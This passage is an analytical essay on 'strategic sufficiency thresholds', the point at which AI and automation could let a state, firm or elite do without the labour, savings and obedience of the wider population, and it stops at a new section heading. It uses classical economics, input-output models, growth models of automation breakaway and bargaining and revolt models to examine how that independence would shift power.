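# Strategic sufficiency thresholds: when AI and automation could let an actor do without the broader population

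## What it would mean to do without the population

A strategic sufficiency threshold is the level of automation, through artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, at which a state, a firm or a small group of people could meet its core needs without the work, money or obedience of most other people. Rulers and owners have always depended on many other people, and many writers think this dependence is one reason ordinary people have a say in politics. If machines could supply enough of what people now supply, that reason would weaken.

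Economists have discussed versions of the idea for two centuries without agreeing on a name. Several newer terms describe related ideas. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour can finance continued automation. "Self-sufficient AI" means machines and infrastructure that could keep copying themselves if every human died. The "intelligence curse" is the argument that those who get their income from AI lose their reason to invest in people.

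The actor is the state, firm or group whose independence is in question. A small group of people in this role is usually called an elite. The broader population is everyone outside the actor and its loyal insiders. Core needs are the goods, services and security that the actor must have to survive and keep its position.

### What people supply

If most people stopped cooperating, a factory owner would have idle machines and no deliveries by the next morning, and soon no customers. A ruler would lose tax receipts within weeks and the power stations perhaps sooner, and could not send the police to restart them if the police had stopped working too. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes this as a small measure of leverage that everyone holds over the powerful: factory workers can sabotage the machines, truck drivers can strike, police can stand back while a protest topples the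 government, and soldiers can mutiny.

| What people supply | What the actor loses without it | What would have to take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Food, power, transport, repairs, care | Machines for each task, and machines that build and mend them |
| Taxes | The means to pay soldiers, officials and creditors | Income from resources, property or state-owned machines |
| Saving | Deposits and pension money that finance investment | Profits large enough to finance it |
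| Custom (buying goods) | Sales revenue | Direct supply from the actor's own machines, or trade with other owners |
| Military and police service | Defence, and the means to enforce orders | Automated weapons and surveillance, or a small loyal force |
| Obedience | Cheap compliance with laws, contracts and property rights | Enough force to compel people or keep them out |

Some of these forms of dependence are more fundamental than others. Taxes, savings and customers' purchases matter because money buys other people's work. An owner whose machines already made everything the owner needed could lose every customer and still meet those needs. Until then, the money matters a great deal, because someone has to pay for the machines.

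An actor's dependence on people also does not automatically give them power. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a better outcome by threatening to withdraw, resist or take. It depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if there is no deal. Automation improves the actor's outside option, because a strike does less harm when machines can do the strikers' jobs. People must also be able to act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food, as Borretti points out, but they could seldom use this as leverage because they were poor, illiterate and scattered.

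An elite that still needs its workers might promise them a permanent income in return for their help in building the machines. Once the machines run, the elite would gain by breaking the promise, and the workers could no longer stop it by withholding their labor. The promise is therefore not credible, which economists call a commitment problem.

### From Ricardo's net revenue to Leontief's horses

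The English economist David Ricardo worked out the productive half of the idea in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. He objected to Adam Smith's view that a country gains by employing a large amount of labour. Ricardo divided a country's yearly produce into wages, profits and rent. Moderate wages only cover the necessary expenses of production, so taxes and savings must come from profits and rent, which he called net revenue.

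In Ricardo's example, five million workers produce food and clothing for ten million people. After the workers take their share, enough remains for five million, and this surplus is the net revenue. If seven million workers instead produce enough for twelve million, the net revenue is the same. The country has two million more inhabitants, but Ricardo held the difference to be "of no importance", since the additional workers would add neither a man to the army and navy nor a guinea to the taxes.

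The subtraction also works in the other direction. The surplus would be the same if one million workers could provision six million people, or if machines could provision five million with no workers. (This illustration is not Ricardo's.) A state at that limit would have productive sufficiency: the ability to produce its core needs, and to replace the machines that make them, without outside labour.

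But Ricardo's surplus, or net revenue, would still support many people, since it consists of food and clothing for sailors, soldiers and other "unproductive" labourers. A government that could spare every farmhand would still need soldiers, who could refuse an order. To end that dependence as well, it would need coercive sufficiency, the ability to hold territory and assets against revolt or attack without many human soldiers or police.

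An actor could have either kind of sufficiency without the other. If machines run an estate but hired men guard it, the owner keeps it only as long as the guards agree. A government with dependable robot soldiers but human miners still needs the miners, though it can make striking very dangerous for them. Borretti's rule of thumb is that a group has a say in the political order if it can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold work. By that rule, an actor that automates only its army or only its economy remains vulnerable to the people it still needs, unless it can stop them from organising. Borretti thinks the Soviet state managed this through surveillance and censorship, even though it depended on a literate workforce. He offers the rule as a sketch and admits that it leaves out priests and others who have held power without fighting or working.

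In notes to the chapter, Ricardo qualified the argument by conceding that workers generally receive more than bare necessities, so part of the net produce goes to them and may help pay for the country's defence. This concession matters a great deal for any modern state that taxes wages. He also protested that the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had misread him as counting the happiness of so many people as nothing, when he had only been answering Smith's claim about national power.

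Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machines did not lessen the demand for labour, a view that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) connect with his broader optimism about the spread of factories. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by Knowable Magazine, that the same cause which raises a country's net revenue may "render the population redundant". Together with his chapter on net revenue, this revised view implies that the state's resources could grow while the demand for its people shrank.

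Jean-Charles-Léonard Simonde de Sismondi, a historian and economist from Geneva, attacked this way of reckoning. Merz (1906) reports that he asked Ricardo in conversation, "is wealth then everything? are men absolutely nothing?" According to Halévy's *Sismondi* (1933), he had begun as a populariser of Smith, confident in 1803 that the nation's capital would always go to maintain productive work. By 1819, when he published *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique*, he was pointing to England, where a tenth of the population lived on public charity despite the country's great wealth.

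A satirical picture often attributed to Sismondi takes Ricardo's reasoning to its conclusion. The king of England, alone on his island, turns a crank, and automata do all the country's work. Turning the crank represents the residual human labour, the hours of human work still needed, directly and upstream, to supply the core needs. One man can do all of it here, which illustrates that an actor can cross the sufficiency threshold once residual human labour falls to what the actor and its loyal insiders can do themselves, even if that is above zero. The picture leaves out who mines the metal for the automata and who repairs the crank.

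Sismondi did not object to machines themselves. In a passage that appears in *Functional socialism*, he supposes a worker who is his own master and whose machine does in two hours what used to take twelve. Such a worker would stop after two hours unless he had some new need. Sismondi traced the trouble to a division between owners whose income represents no work and workers who own nothing. Halévy explains that competition would widen this division, because a manufacturer with a better process would enlarge his factory and ruin his rivals before they could copy him.

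The British economist James Meade returned to ownership in lectures that he gave in Stockholm in 1964. The usual question about automation, wrote Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, was what people would do with their leisure. He thought it the wrong question, since output per hour might become enormous while nearly all of it went to a few property owners. He expressed the danger in a formula. Let *q* be the share of all personal income that people earn by working, *p* the share of property income that goes to some rich group, and *l* the same group's share of earnings. The group's share of total income is then

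*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *l q*

Meade estimated very roughly that the richest 5 per cent in the United Kingdom in 1959 received 66 per cent of property income (*p*) and 17 per cent of earnings (*l*). With earnings at 85 per cent of all income (*q*), about their level at the time, the group received 24 per cent of all income. If automation lowered *q* to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, the group's share would rise to 29 per cent. With *q* at zero, the same formula gives 66 per cent, because all income would come from property.

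Meade feared that a drastic fall in *q* would turn Britain into a rich version of Mauritius, an island where sugar estates held most of the good land and labour was plentiful. The automated industries would need few workers, wages would fall, and other workers would serve the very rich as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids". He called the result the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and thought it hideous. Its owners would still not have crossed the threshold, because they would rely on the small workforce in the automated industries and on somebody to protect their property.

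Wassily Leontief, another economist, compared workers with horses. Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, gives the figures behind the comparison: between 1900 and 1960 the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million, as cars and tractors took over their work. People had kept so many horses only because they were useful. Turchin is interested in where the comparison fails. Unlike horses, people have social power and can rebel, and he expects AI to threaten the jobs of lawyers and other graduates, who tend to have the skills and connections to organise against a regime. An actor moving towards the threshold would have to get through a period when it still depended on many of the people it was displacing.

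### What the threshold is not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. It could arrive well before any actor became self-sufficient, because the data centres running it would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, which software cannot supply on its own. A household with modest wants might manage without AGI, using narrow machines that farm, generate power and keep intruders out.

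A low labour share, meaning that wages are a small part of national income, is also a poor guide. Wages tend to follow what one more worker would add to output, whereas the threshold depends on what would happen if nearly all the workers left. Mauritius had so much labour that, on Meade's analysis, efficiency called for very low wages. Yet between 1956 and 1959, union pressure raised the wage in the sugar industry by some 45 per cent while the cost of living stayed constant. The estates could easily spare one cane-cutter, but not all of them. The labour share can also fall because workers lose bargaining power without becoming less necessary. Turchin cites research finding that weaker unions, weaker labour standards and new contract terms held down American pay more than supply and demand did.

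The labour share might stay high after an actor had crossed the threshold. Borretti quotes a forecast by Alex Imas that spending will move towards care, teaching, hospitality and live performance, where customers pay for the human element. There might then be plenty of well-paid jobs and no mass unemployment. Borretti replies that nothing would happen if every podcaster and boutique fitness instructor went on strike. Workers' leverage depends on whether their work is materially vital, however many of them have jobs.

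He raises the objection that rich countries have moved heavily into services without becoming more authoritarian. He answers that although services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of dockers and truck drivers. He is rightly uneasy about this answer because it is hard to falsify, as it would fit the survival of democracy at every stage short of full automation. The narrower point, that employment and leverage need not go together, does not depend on it. Mass unemployment without sufficiency is easier to picture, since in a deep slump employers dismiss millions and still cannot run the railways without the workers who remain.

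### Why the threshold moves

The level of technology needed to do without the population differs between actors. A household needs little but could not defend much. A firm may have highly automated plants and still rely on suppliers, customers, and the courts and police that enforce its ownership of them. A state has its own police and can draw on its territory, but it has far more to defend. Several firms and a government could pool mines, chip plants and weapons to reach the threshold sooner than any of them could alone, but each would then depend on partners that could defect.

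A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil or gas rather than on taxing its people's work, is an early case of sufficiency, but only with respect to its own taxpayers. It still needs foreign buyers for the resource, and it commonly spends the proceeds on goods, weapons and expertise from abroad. It now depends on foreigners instead of its citizens, and foreigners also belong to the broader population as defined above.

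Whether an actor could do without the population depends heavily on which needs count as core. Bare survival is a low bar. Maintaining the present luxury of the very rich is a higher one. If that luxury includes human company and service, as it did for Meade's millionaires, better machines will not remove the need for people, though a few hundred loyal servants might meet it. Military parity is the most demanding standard because it depends partly on rivals' strength. An actor that could feed and guard itself with machines alone might still fall behind a rival that used both the same machines and a willing population.

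How long independence must last matters just as much. A well-stocked bunker is enough for a year, and people could build one long before computers. To last ten years, the occupants also need spare parts and someone or something able to fit them. Over a generation, the machines wear out, and then so do the machines that made them, so the actor has to run the whole production chain from ore to finished part with whatever human labor it still commands.

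## How much human work an independent actor would still need

Wassily Leontief developed the standard method for tracing a chain of production. His input-output tables list how much of each industry's product every other industry uses. With such a table and a list of core needs, one can work out how much of each product an economy must make to meet those needs and how many hours of human work that takes.

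### The production model

The model starts from the core basket, *c*, which lists how much of each final good the actor must have each year, such as food, electricity and drones. The input matrix, *A*, records how much of each good goes into one unit of every other good. *A* has to include wear when the question is whether the actor could be independent. If a lathe lasts ten years, each year's production uses up a tenth of a lathe, and somebody must make the replacement.

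Let *x* be the list of total outputs. Part of *x* goes back into production and the rest is the core basket, so

*x* = *Ax* + *c*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number one. The inverse is shorthand for an endless sum, *c* + *Ac* + *A*²*c* + …. The first term is the basket itself, the next is the inputs to the basket, then come the inputs to those inputs, and so on back to the mine.

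If *l* lists the hours of human work per unit of output in each industry, the residual human labour is

*H* = *l* · *x*

An actor has productive sufficiency when its insiders can work at least *H* hours and it holds the land, ore and energy that *x* requires. The list of industries can include guard duty, with its own hours, but a count of hours cannot show whether the guards would obey.

The calculation only makes sense if the technology yields more than it uses up. The test for this is the Hawkins-Simon condition, which the philosopher David Hawkins and the economist Herbert Simon published in 1949. *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions* (Parys, 2021) gives the simplest case, an economy with a single good, which is viable if making one unit uses up less than one unit. With many goods, every group of industries must be able to make more of its own products than it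 consumes, given whatever it needs from outside.

An economy can fail even if no industry uses much of its own product. Suppose making a unit of machinery takes half a unit of chips, and making a unit of chips wears out three units of machinery. Making the chips for one unit of machinery then wears out one and a half units of machinery, so both industries shrink no matter how hard people work.

Giorgi (2023), in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, explains that a technology that can yield a surplus of every good in some proportions can also supply any other basket of final goods. An actor with such a technology can therefore switch from making butter to making drones, but its available working hours and resources limit how much it can make.

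Labour does not appear in the Hawkins-Simon condition, so an economy can satisfy it and still need millions of workers. Robots and data centres reduce the hours in *l*, but they wear out and use electricity, which raises the entries in *A*. The condition therefore has to be checked again for the new technology.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post last revised in May 2026, in effect tests whether a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, using official American tables covering 398 industries. It adds one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing, and assigns every industry enough of both to replace its workers. If all output went back into production, an economy with $30,000 robots could double in about 1.2 years at present operating hours. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, which is close to today's prices for humanoid robots (in the low hundreds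 of thousands of dollars), doubling would take 2.1 years. Either result implies that the economy would produce far more than it needed to replace what wore out, which is good evidence that materials and wear would not prevent it from reproducing itself. But the calculation is no evidence that full automation is near, because it assumes robots and AI that can already do all the work. The post acknowledges that current robots may lack the necessary dexterity and intelligence.

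### A worked example

A hypothetical economy makes only consumer goods and machines (all the numbers are invented). The core basket is 100 units of consumer goods. Making each unit uses up 0.5 machine units, and making each machine unit uses up 0.2 machine units.

The consumer industry needs 50 machine units. Making those takes 10 more, which take 2 more, and so on, for a total of 62.5. This equals 50 divided by 0.8, because making each machine unit uses up 0.2 units, leaving 0.8.

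Human work comes to 0.2 hours per consumer unit and 0.4 hours per machine unit. The hours can be in thousands or millions without affecting the argument. Residual human labour is

*H* = (0.2 × 100) + (0.4 × 62.5) = 20 + 25 = 45

More than half of the work is upstream of the consumer-goods factory, in building machines. Automating 90 per cent of the factory's labour cuts its hours from 20 to 2, but *H* falls only from 45 to 27, because the machine builders still work 25 hours.

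Now suppose the insiders can work 5 hours. The consumer industry takes 2 of them, which leaves 3 for producing 62.5 machine units. Labour in the machine industry must therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.048 hours per unit, a cut of 88 per cent.

| Case | Consumer industry hours | Machine industry hours | Total (*H*) | Within 5 insider hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 20 | 25 | 45 | No |
| 90% of consumer-industry labour automated | 2 | 25 | 27 | No |
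| The same, but each consumer unit now uses 0.86 machine units | 2 | 43 | 45 | No |
| 90% automated in the consumer industry, 88% in the machine industry | 2 | 3 | 5 | Just |
| 90% automated in both | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Yes |

In the third case, the automated factory needs so much more equipment that building it takes as much extra work as the automation saves. That forecast is probably too pessimistic. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot making and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Still, an actor that counts only the jobs disappearing from its own factories will overestimate its progress.

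A smaller basket also lowers *H*. Even without automation, each consumer unit takes 0.45 hours of work, so 5 insider hours could supply about 11 units. Subsistence farmers live roughly this way.

The arithmetic assumes that a tenth of the output takes a tenth of the work. That is about right for a vegetable garden, but a chip plant needs a minimum crew however few chips it makes. If the machine industry in the example needed at least 10 hours to run, 5 insider hours would not be enough for any basket that required new machines. So small actors may have to wait longer than their modest needs suggest, unless they can buy the difficult parts from someone else.

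### Specialists, stockpiles and ore

*H* adds up hours as if anyone could do any of the work. Suppose each machine unit takes 0.001 hours of lens polishing, which only a few people know how to do. Making 62.5 machine units would then take about 0.06 hours of polishing, or 0.14 per cent of the 45 hours. If a fifth of the polishers left and nobody could replace them, machine output would fall to 50 units, which is enough for a basket of 80. If they all left, machine building would stop at once, and consumer goods production would stop as the existing machines wore out.

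The model should count each skill separately and require insiders to cover every one, because an actor with plenty of insider hours in total may still lack an essential skill. Statistical tables are little help in finding such gaps, since even one with 398 industries groups simple components with parts that only a few plants can make. However, an actor could recruit a few hundred specialists as insiders, which would be impossible with a whole workforce.

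How long the actor could manage without them depends on its stocks. Suppose it has automated 90 per cent of the consumer industry in the example and put aside 500 spare machine units. It can then shut down the machine industry, which leaves 2 hours of work for insiders who can supply 5. The consumer industry wears out 50 machine units a year, so the stock lasts ten years. If the insiders spend their 3 spare hours building machines, they add a net 6 units a year, and the stock lasts a little over eleven years.

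But people have to do the work of building a stockpile in advance. At the original labour requirements, those 500 units take 250 hours to make. The actor has to get most of those hours from the people it hopes to do without, and they might realise what the stockpile is for.

American depreciation figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* give a rough idea of how long an industrial economy could keep running on its existing equipment and structures. Equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. Without replacement, half the equipment would be gone in about three to seven years and half the structures in 17 to 34. The real times are probably longer, because a large share of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, and an obsolete machine still works. But production could stop sooner than these averages suggest, because the failure of one part, such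 as a control board, can shut down a whole power station.

If the actor can build a substitute, a stockpile only has to last until the substitute is ready. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Training a replacement for a specialist could take longer than either.

As ore grades slowly decline, the mining entries in *A* rise, and each tonne of metal takes more machines and hours to produce. The average copper ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent metal, against roughly 2 per cent in 1900, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. An economy that only maintains itself is less affected than a growing one, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use and much of it could be recycled.

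### When the threshold is sharp

Residual hours fall gradually as automation spreads. If it spread evenly across both industries in the example, *H* would be 22.5 hours when machines did half the work, 9 hours at 80 per cent, and 5 hours at just under 89 per cent. An actor at 80 per cent has not crossed the threshold, but if everyone else walked out, its 5 insider hours would still supply about 56 units of the 100-unit basket. An actor willing to live on that has already crossed. When insiders can do the missing work, then, the amount an actor can supply without everyone else grows gradually as automation spreads.

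Output falls steeply when needed skills are missing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, describes production as a long list of complementary tasks, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Machines can do a share *b* of the tasks. As *b* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and each time the unautomated share halves, twice as many people are available for each one. But the formula implies that output without any people is zero whenever *b* is below one. Automation can therefore reduce the number of people production requires to almost none, but losing all of them would still stop production.

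*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes a similar pattern for jobs. A person keeps a job until machines can do all its core tasks. If a job has τ core tasks and machines can do a share β of all tasks, scattered independently across jobs, the chance that machines can do the whole job is β to the power τ. For jobs with ten core tasks, people still fill 99.9 per cent of them when β is 50 per cent, 65 per cent when it is 90 per cent, and under 10 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Most of the jobs are lost only as machines take over the last tenth of tasks.

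Real employers would reduce this effect by regrouping tasks, so that ten jobs with one human task each become one job with ten. Tasks that are hard to automate also tend to cluster, which breaks the assumption of independence and would leave some jobs safe for longer while others were automated early. The hours in *H* give a better estimate of how many people an actor needs, and the list of uncovered skills is a better guide to whether it could cope with losing them.

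### Financing automation without workers' savings

Much of the money for machines has come from workers' savings, so automation may destroy the wages that help finance it. Edhan and Hellman work out the conditions for "automation breakaway", in which automation can pay for itself.

They add a third factor to the usual capital and labour. Artificial labour, Λ, is AI and robotic capacity that does the work of people but that an owner can buy and accumulate like a machine. Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* and on a blend *M* of human labour *L* and artificial labour:

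*Y* = *K*^α · *M*^(1−α)

*M* = [(1 − β) · *a*^θ · *L*^ρ + β · Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs. The term *a*^θ measures how much AI raises the productivity of people in the remaining tasks. A higher ρ, which lies between zero and one, means artificial labour can replace human labour more easily. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to physical capital.

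Each kind of income has its own saving rate. Let *S* be the saving out of income from capital and artificial labour, and let *T* be the least investment that maintains the whole system and extends automation at some required pace. The breakaway surplus is

*B* = *S* − *T*

and breakaway holds when *B* is at least zero. Suppose output is 100, required investment is 20, and the saving rate out of non-labour income is 30 per cent (again, the figures are only illustrative). If non-labour income is 50, it yields savings of 15 and automation still needs 5 from workers. If non-labour income rises to 70, it yields 21, and automation can continue without them.

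Total output is the same in both cases. If workers also save 30 per cent, total saving is 30 in both cases, which more than covers the 20. The cases differ in whose income the saving comes from, which matters to an actor only if workers might stop saving, put their money elsewhere or lose their wages.

Edhan and Hellman call breakaway dynamically viable if an economy that reaches it stays there, since breakaway in one year does not guarantee it in the next. The surplus must not shrink as the economy evolves from the boundary, where it is only just large enough. In their simplest version, where the stocks of machines and artificial labour stay constant and only the automated share of tasks, β, rises, each further step of automation must add at least as much non-labour saving as it adds to the cost of the next step. This could become difficult, because the cost of advancing at a given pace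 is inversely proportional to the share of tasks still unautomated. An advance at β = 0.9 costs five times as much as the same advance at β = 0.5. Edhan and Hellman let the required pace slow near full automation, which may keep the cost from growing without limit, but how much it slows is an assumption.

Further automation moves income from workers to the owners of artificial labour, which always adds to non-labour saving as long as those owners save anything. It also affects saving by changing total output, which can rise or fall. Output falls when artificial labour is scarcer or less effective than the human labour it replaces. Breakaway can therefore strengthen while the economy shrinks.

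This happens in their formula with some illustrative numbers. Suppose α is one third, ρ is one half and *a*^θ is one, with 100 units of human labour and 80 of artificial labour, and output is scaled to 100 when β is 0.5. Non-labour income is then 64.8, and a 30 per cent saving rate yields 19.4, just short of the required 20. If β rises to 0.6, output falls to 98.5, but non-labour income rises to 70.5 and the saving from it to 21.1. The economy has then reached breakaway, provided that the rise in β has not pushed required investment above 21.1. Workers' income falls by a fifth, from 35.2 to 28.0.

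The model takes the required advance of automation as given and doesn't explain who would automate at a loss. A competitive firm that could see the loss would keep its workers. But a state or an elite that valued independence for its own sake might accept a smaller economy in exchange, so the result is relevant to such actors.

Edhan and Hellman also consider an investor who could manage without workers' savings but may keep using them. They assume that outside money carries extra costs, such as contracts and loss of control, and that giving it up quickly is expensive. Under these assumptions, the investor starts to cut back while workers' savings are still worth having, because wages will fall later and a slow withdrawal is cheaper. This conclusion depends on the assumed extra cost, which the paper does not estimate.

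At breakaway, owners no longer need workers' saving, but they may still need their labour and obedience. Edhan and Hellman state that an economy can reach breakaway with β well below one, when people still do many of the tasks, and that a highly automated economy can fall short of it. In the two-industry example, owners could easily finance every new machine themselves but still needed 45 hours of human work for their next meal. The model does not include police, soldiers or the enforcement of property rights.

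It also cannot measure what a general strike would do. Edhan and Hellman call the unautomated tasks "human-essential", but their formula gives positive output even with no human labour, because ρ is above zero. With the numbers above and β at 0.6, a complete walkout would cut output from 98.5 to about 47. In Trammell and Korinek's task model, the same walkout would cut output to zero.

Edhan and Hellman sort saving by the kind of income it comes from, so the dividends of a teachers' pension fund count as non-labour saving. An economy could therefore pass their test while much of its investment still came from ordinary people's retirement money. To do without the population's savings, an elite would have to own the capital itself.

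### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek are interested in the physical side of the same process. In their simplest case machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

*A* is now a single number rather than the input matrix. When output consists of machines, *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build per year. *B* is the productivity of labour. Suppose each machine can build 0.3 machines a year, owners reinvest two thirds of that output, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The stock then grows by 10 per cent a year with no workers at all, while human labour grows slowly or not at all, so the workers' share of income, *BL* divided by *Y*, tends to zero. If *A* also rises, growth in the model speeds up without limit. The final version, which Trammell and Korinek published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, retains the conclusion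 that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, though wages could rise or fall.

Self-replication in this sense means that machines make more machines than wear out, which is close to the Hawkins-Simon condition. Edhan and Hellman rightly distinguish it from breakaway, because machines able to copy themselves will not multiply if their owners consume the proceeds, and owners with ample savings can still depend on people to build their machines.

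Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy where machines replicate without human help but consumer goods still take labour. They soon set it aside, because the steady labour share that interests growth theorists requires one exact form of the production function, but it deserves more attention when the question is independence. In the worked example, it corresponds to cutting labour in the machine industry to zero and leaving the consumer industry unchanged, which gives *H* = 20. In Trammell and Korinek's version, consumer output is zero without workers, however many machines there are, so an actor in that position would still need people to produce food.

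Land and minerals could slow growth. If they account for 5 per cent of income and are neither easy nor impossible to replace, Trammell and Korinek find that growth no longer accelerates without limit, although automation would still raise its long-run rate more than tenfold. They do not expect a hard limit soon, because natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. These figures are for the whole world, however, and an actor cut off from trade has only its own territory. The same mathematics applies to workers whose skills others cannot acquire, who can slow an economy even when every other kind of work is automated.

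Trammell and Korinek point out that full automation can happen even if robots stay expensive, because rising wages will eventually make it worth buying a machine that can do all human work. A profit-seeking firm would switch at that point. An actor that wants independence could move earlier, by building expensive robots as a reserve while still employing people who cost less. Employment and wages would then look much as before, although the actor could already survive a walkout.

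## What sufficiency does to bargaining power

An actor that could survive a walkout may keep its workers, but they can no longer expect the same terms. Bargaining theory gives a rough idea of how much worse the terms would be.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in 1950 how two rational parties would divide the benefits of working together. Let *S* be joint output, everything that the actor and the population can produce in a year if they cooperate. Let *d*ₑ be the actor's outside option and *d*ₚ the population's. A deal then yields *S* − *d*ₑ − *d*ₚ more than the two could have separately. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If the population's gain carries a weight of *b* and the actor's a weight of 1 − *b*, the population gets

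*d*ₚ + *b*(*S* − *d*ₑ − *d*ₚ)

and the actor gets the rest.

Suppose joint output is 100, the actor could make 20 alone, the population could make 10 alone, and *b* is one half (invented numbers, like all those that follow). Working together adds 70. Each side takes 35 of that, so the population ends up with 45.

Now suppose automation raises joint output to 300 and the actor's outside option to 280. A deal then adds only 10 to what the two sides would have without one, and the population gets 15. That is 5 per cent of the total and a third of what the population got before, even though output has tripled.

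The actor's independence causes this loss, and growth alone would not. If joint output rose to 300 while the actor could still make only 100 alone, the population would get 105. As long as *d*ₚ stays the same, people's income depends on *S* − *d*ₑ, the amount the actor would lose if they all left. That amount starts at 80, falls to 20 in the first case and rises to 200 in the second.

As the actor's outside option climbs towards 290, the population's income falls towards 10, its own outside option. That income then depends heavily on what people keep for themselves, such as farmland, homes, tools and the freedom to trade with one another. The actor has a reason to take these things. If it seizes resources that yield 8, then *d*ₚ falls to 2 and *d*ₑ rises to 288. A deal still adds 10, and the population gets 7.

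With equal weights, the actor's income is (*S* + *d*ₑ − *d*ₚ)/2, so the actor gains as much from lowering the population's outside option by one unit as from raising its own by one unit. It would gain 4 by fencing people off from land that nobody needs while the deal lasts.

The weight *b* depends largely on patience. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found that when two sides haggle by taking turns to make offers, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. That pressure can come from impatience or from the risk that talks collapse. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain that when it comes mainly from impatience, each side's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. If people who must eat this week discount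 twice as fast as the actor, *b* is one third, and the 45 in the first example becomes 33. When the risk of collapse matters more, the weights move towards equality.

### Options that end the talks

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for routinely putting outside options into Nash's formula. They argued that an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share its owner would otherwise get, in which case the owner gets exactly its value. Someone who expects 50 from the talks gains nothing by mentioning an alternative worth 20, because they wouldn't really leave to take it. Their prediction did well in the experiment compared with the conventional one.

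The two rules make quite different predictions about the approach to the threshold. In the table, joint output is 300, the population's outside option is 10 and the weights are equal. The last column assumes that neither side has any income during the talks.

| Actor's outside option | Population gets, if both sides can live on their options during the dispute | Population gets, if taking an option ends the talks |
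|---|---|---|
| 20 | 145 | 150 |
| 150 | 80 | 150 |
| 200 | 55 | 100 |
| 280 | 15 | 20 |
| 290 | 10 | 10 |

Under the second rule, people lose nothing until the actor could make half the output alone. After that, they lose one unit for each additional unit it could make alone. This rule suits an owner who would have to sell up and move abroad. The first rule suits an owner whose machines keep running throughout the strike, because the outcome then depends on each side's income during the stalemate. An actor with productive sufficiency is like the owner whose machines keep running, though the two rules nearly agree at that point.

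### The threat of revolt

People can also try to take what they are not offered. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) model this threat in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* A rich elite rules a poor majority, which can rise up in any period. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the poor in control of the economy for good, but it destroys a share of the capital that varies from period to period. When enough would survive that the poor would prefer revolution to staying poor, the elite has to offer them something better. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the revolution constraint.

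Real revolts often fail, so the calculation has to include the chance of success. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) does this for wars between states in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In his model, the value of fighting is the chance of winning multiplied by what would survive the war, and the smallest offer that prevents war is equal to that value.

Suppose a revolt would have a 40 per cent chance of success and would destroy half of output. When joint output is 100, a revolt is worth 20 to the population. People already get 45 from their work, so the threat of revolt adds nothing. When joint output is 300, a revolt is worth 60, while their work earns them only 15. Productive sufficiency alone has made revolt more attractive, because people have more to capture and less to lose. The actor would do best to pay them the 60, since that leaves it with 240, whereas fighting would leave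 it with an expected 90. People would then receive more than the 45 they got when their work was needed.

Acemoglu and Robinson note that some assets, such as human skill, are harder to expropriate than others. Rebels might therefore gain more from capturing an automated economy than one that depends on engineers who have fled. But an owner could design machines that are useless to a captor. If only 5 per cent of output survived a takeover, the revolt would be worth 6.

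If automated security cuts the chance of success to 2 per cent, the revolt is worth 3, and the actor can go back to paying 15. Any chance below 10 per cent would allow this, because a revolt would then be worth less than 15. The threat of revolt would also no longer protect what people own. Even if the actor took everything, people would still get 5 for their work, which is more than the 3 they could expect from rebelling.

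| Sufficiency of the actor | Population's income from the bargain | Value of a revolt | What the actor has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Productive only | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Coercive only | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Both | 15 | 3 | 15 |

The order in which an actor crosses the two thresholds therefore matters a great deal. If it automates production first, the population's income rises from 45 to 60 before dropping to 15, and the actor has to get through a dangerous period. It can avoid that period by automating security first.

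The third row probably overstates how well the population would do. An actor with nothing to fear from a revolt can seize land while it still needs workers, and taking resources that yield 8 units would cut their income from 45 to 37. It can also ban unions, which would make it harder for people to hold out. But its power is limited, because it would still lose 72 of its 100 units if everybody stopped work.

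The 40 per cent figure is too high for a population that cannot organise. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nobody leaves the fighting to others because the rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. Acemoglu and Robinson set aside the harder problem that people may stay at home because they expect everyone else to. Surveillance that kept people from finding out who else was willing to fight could lower the chance of success long before robot soldiers existed.

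### Promises made before the threshold

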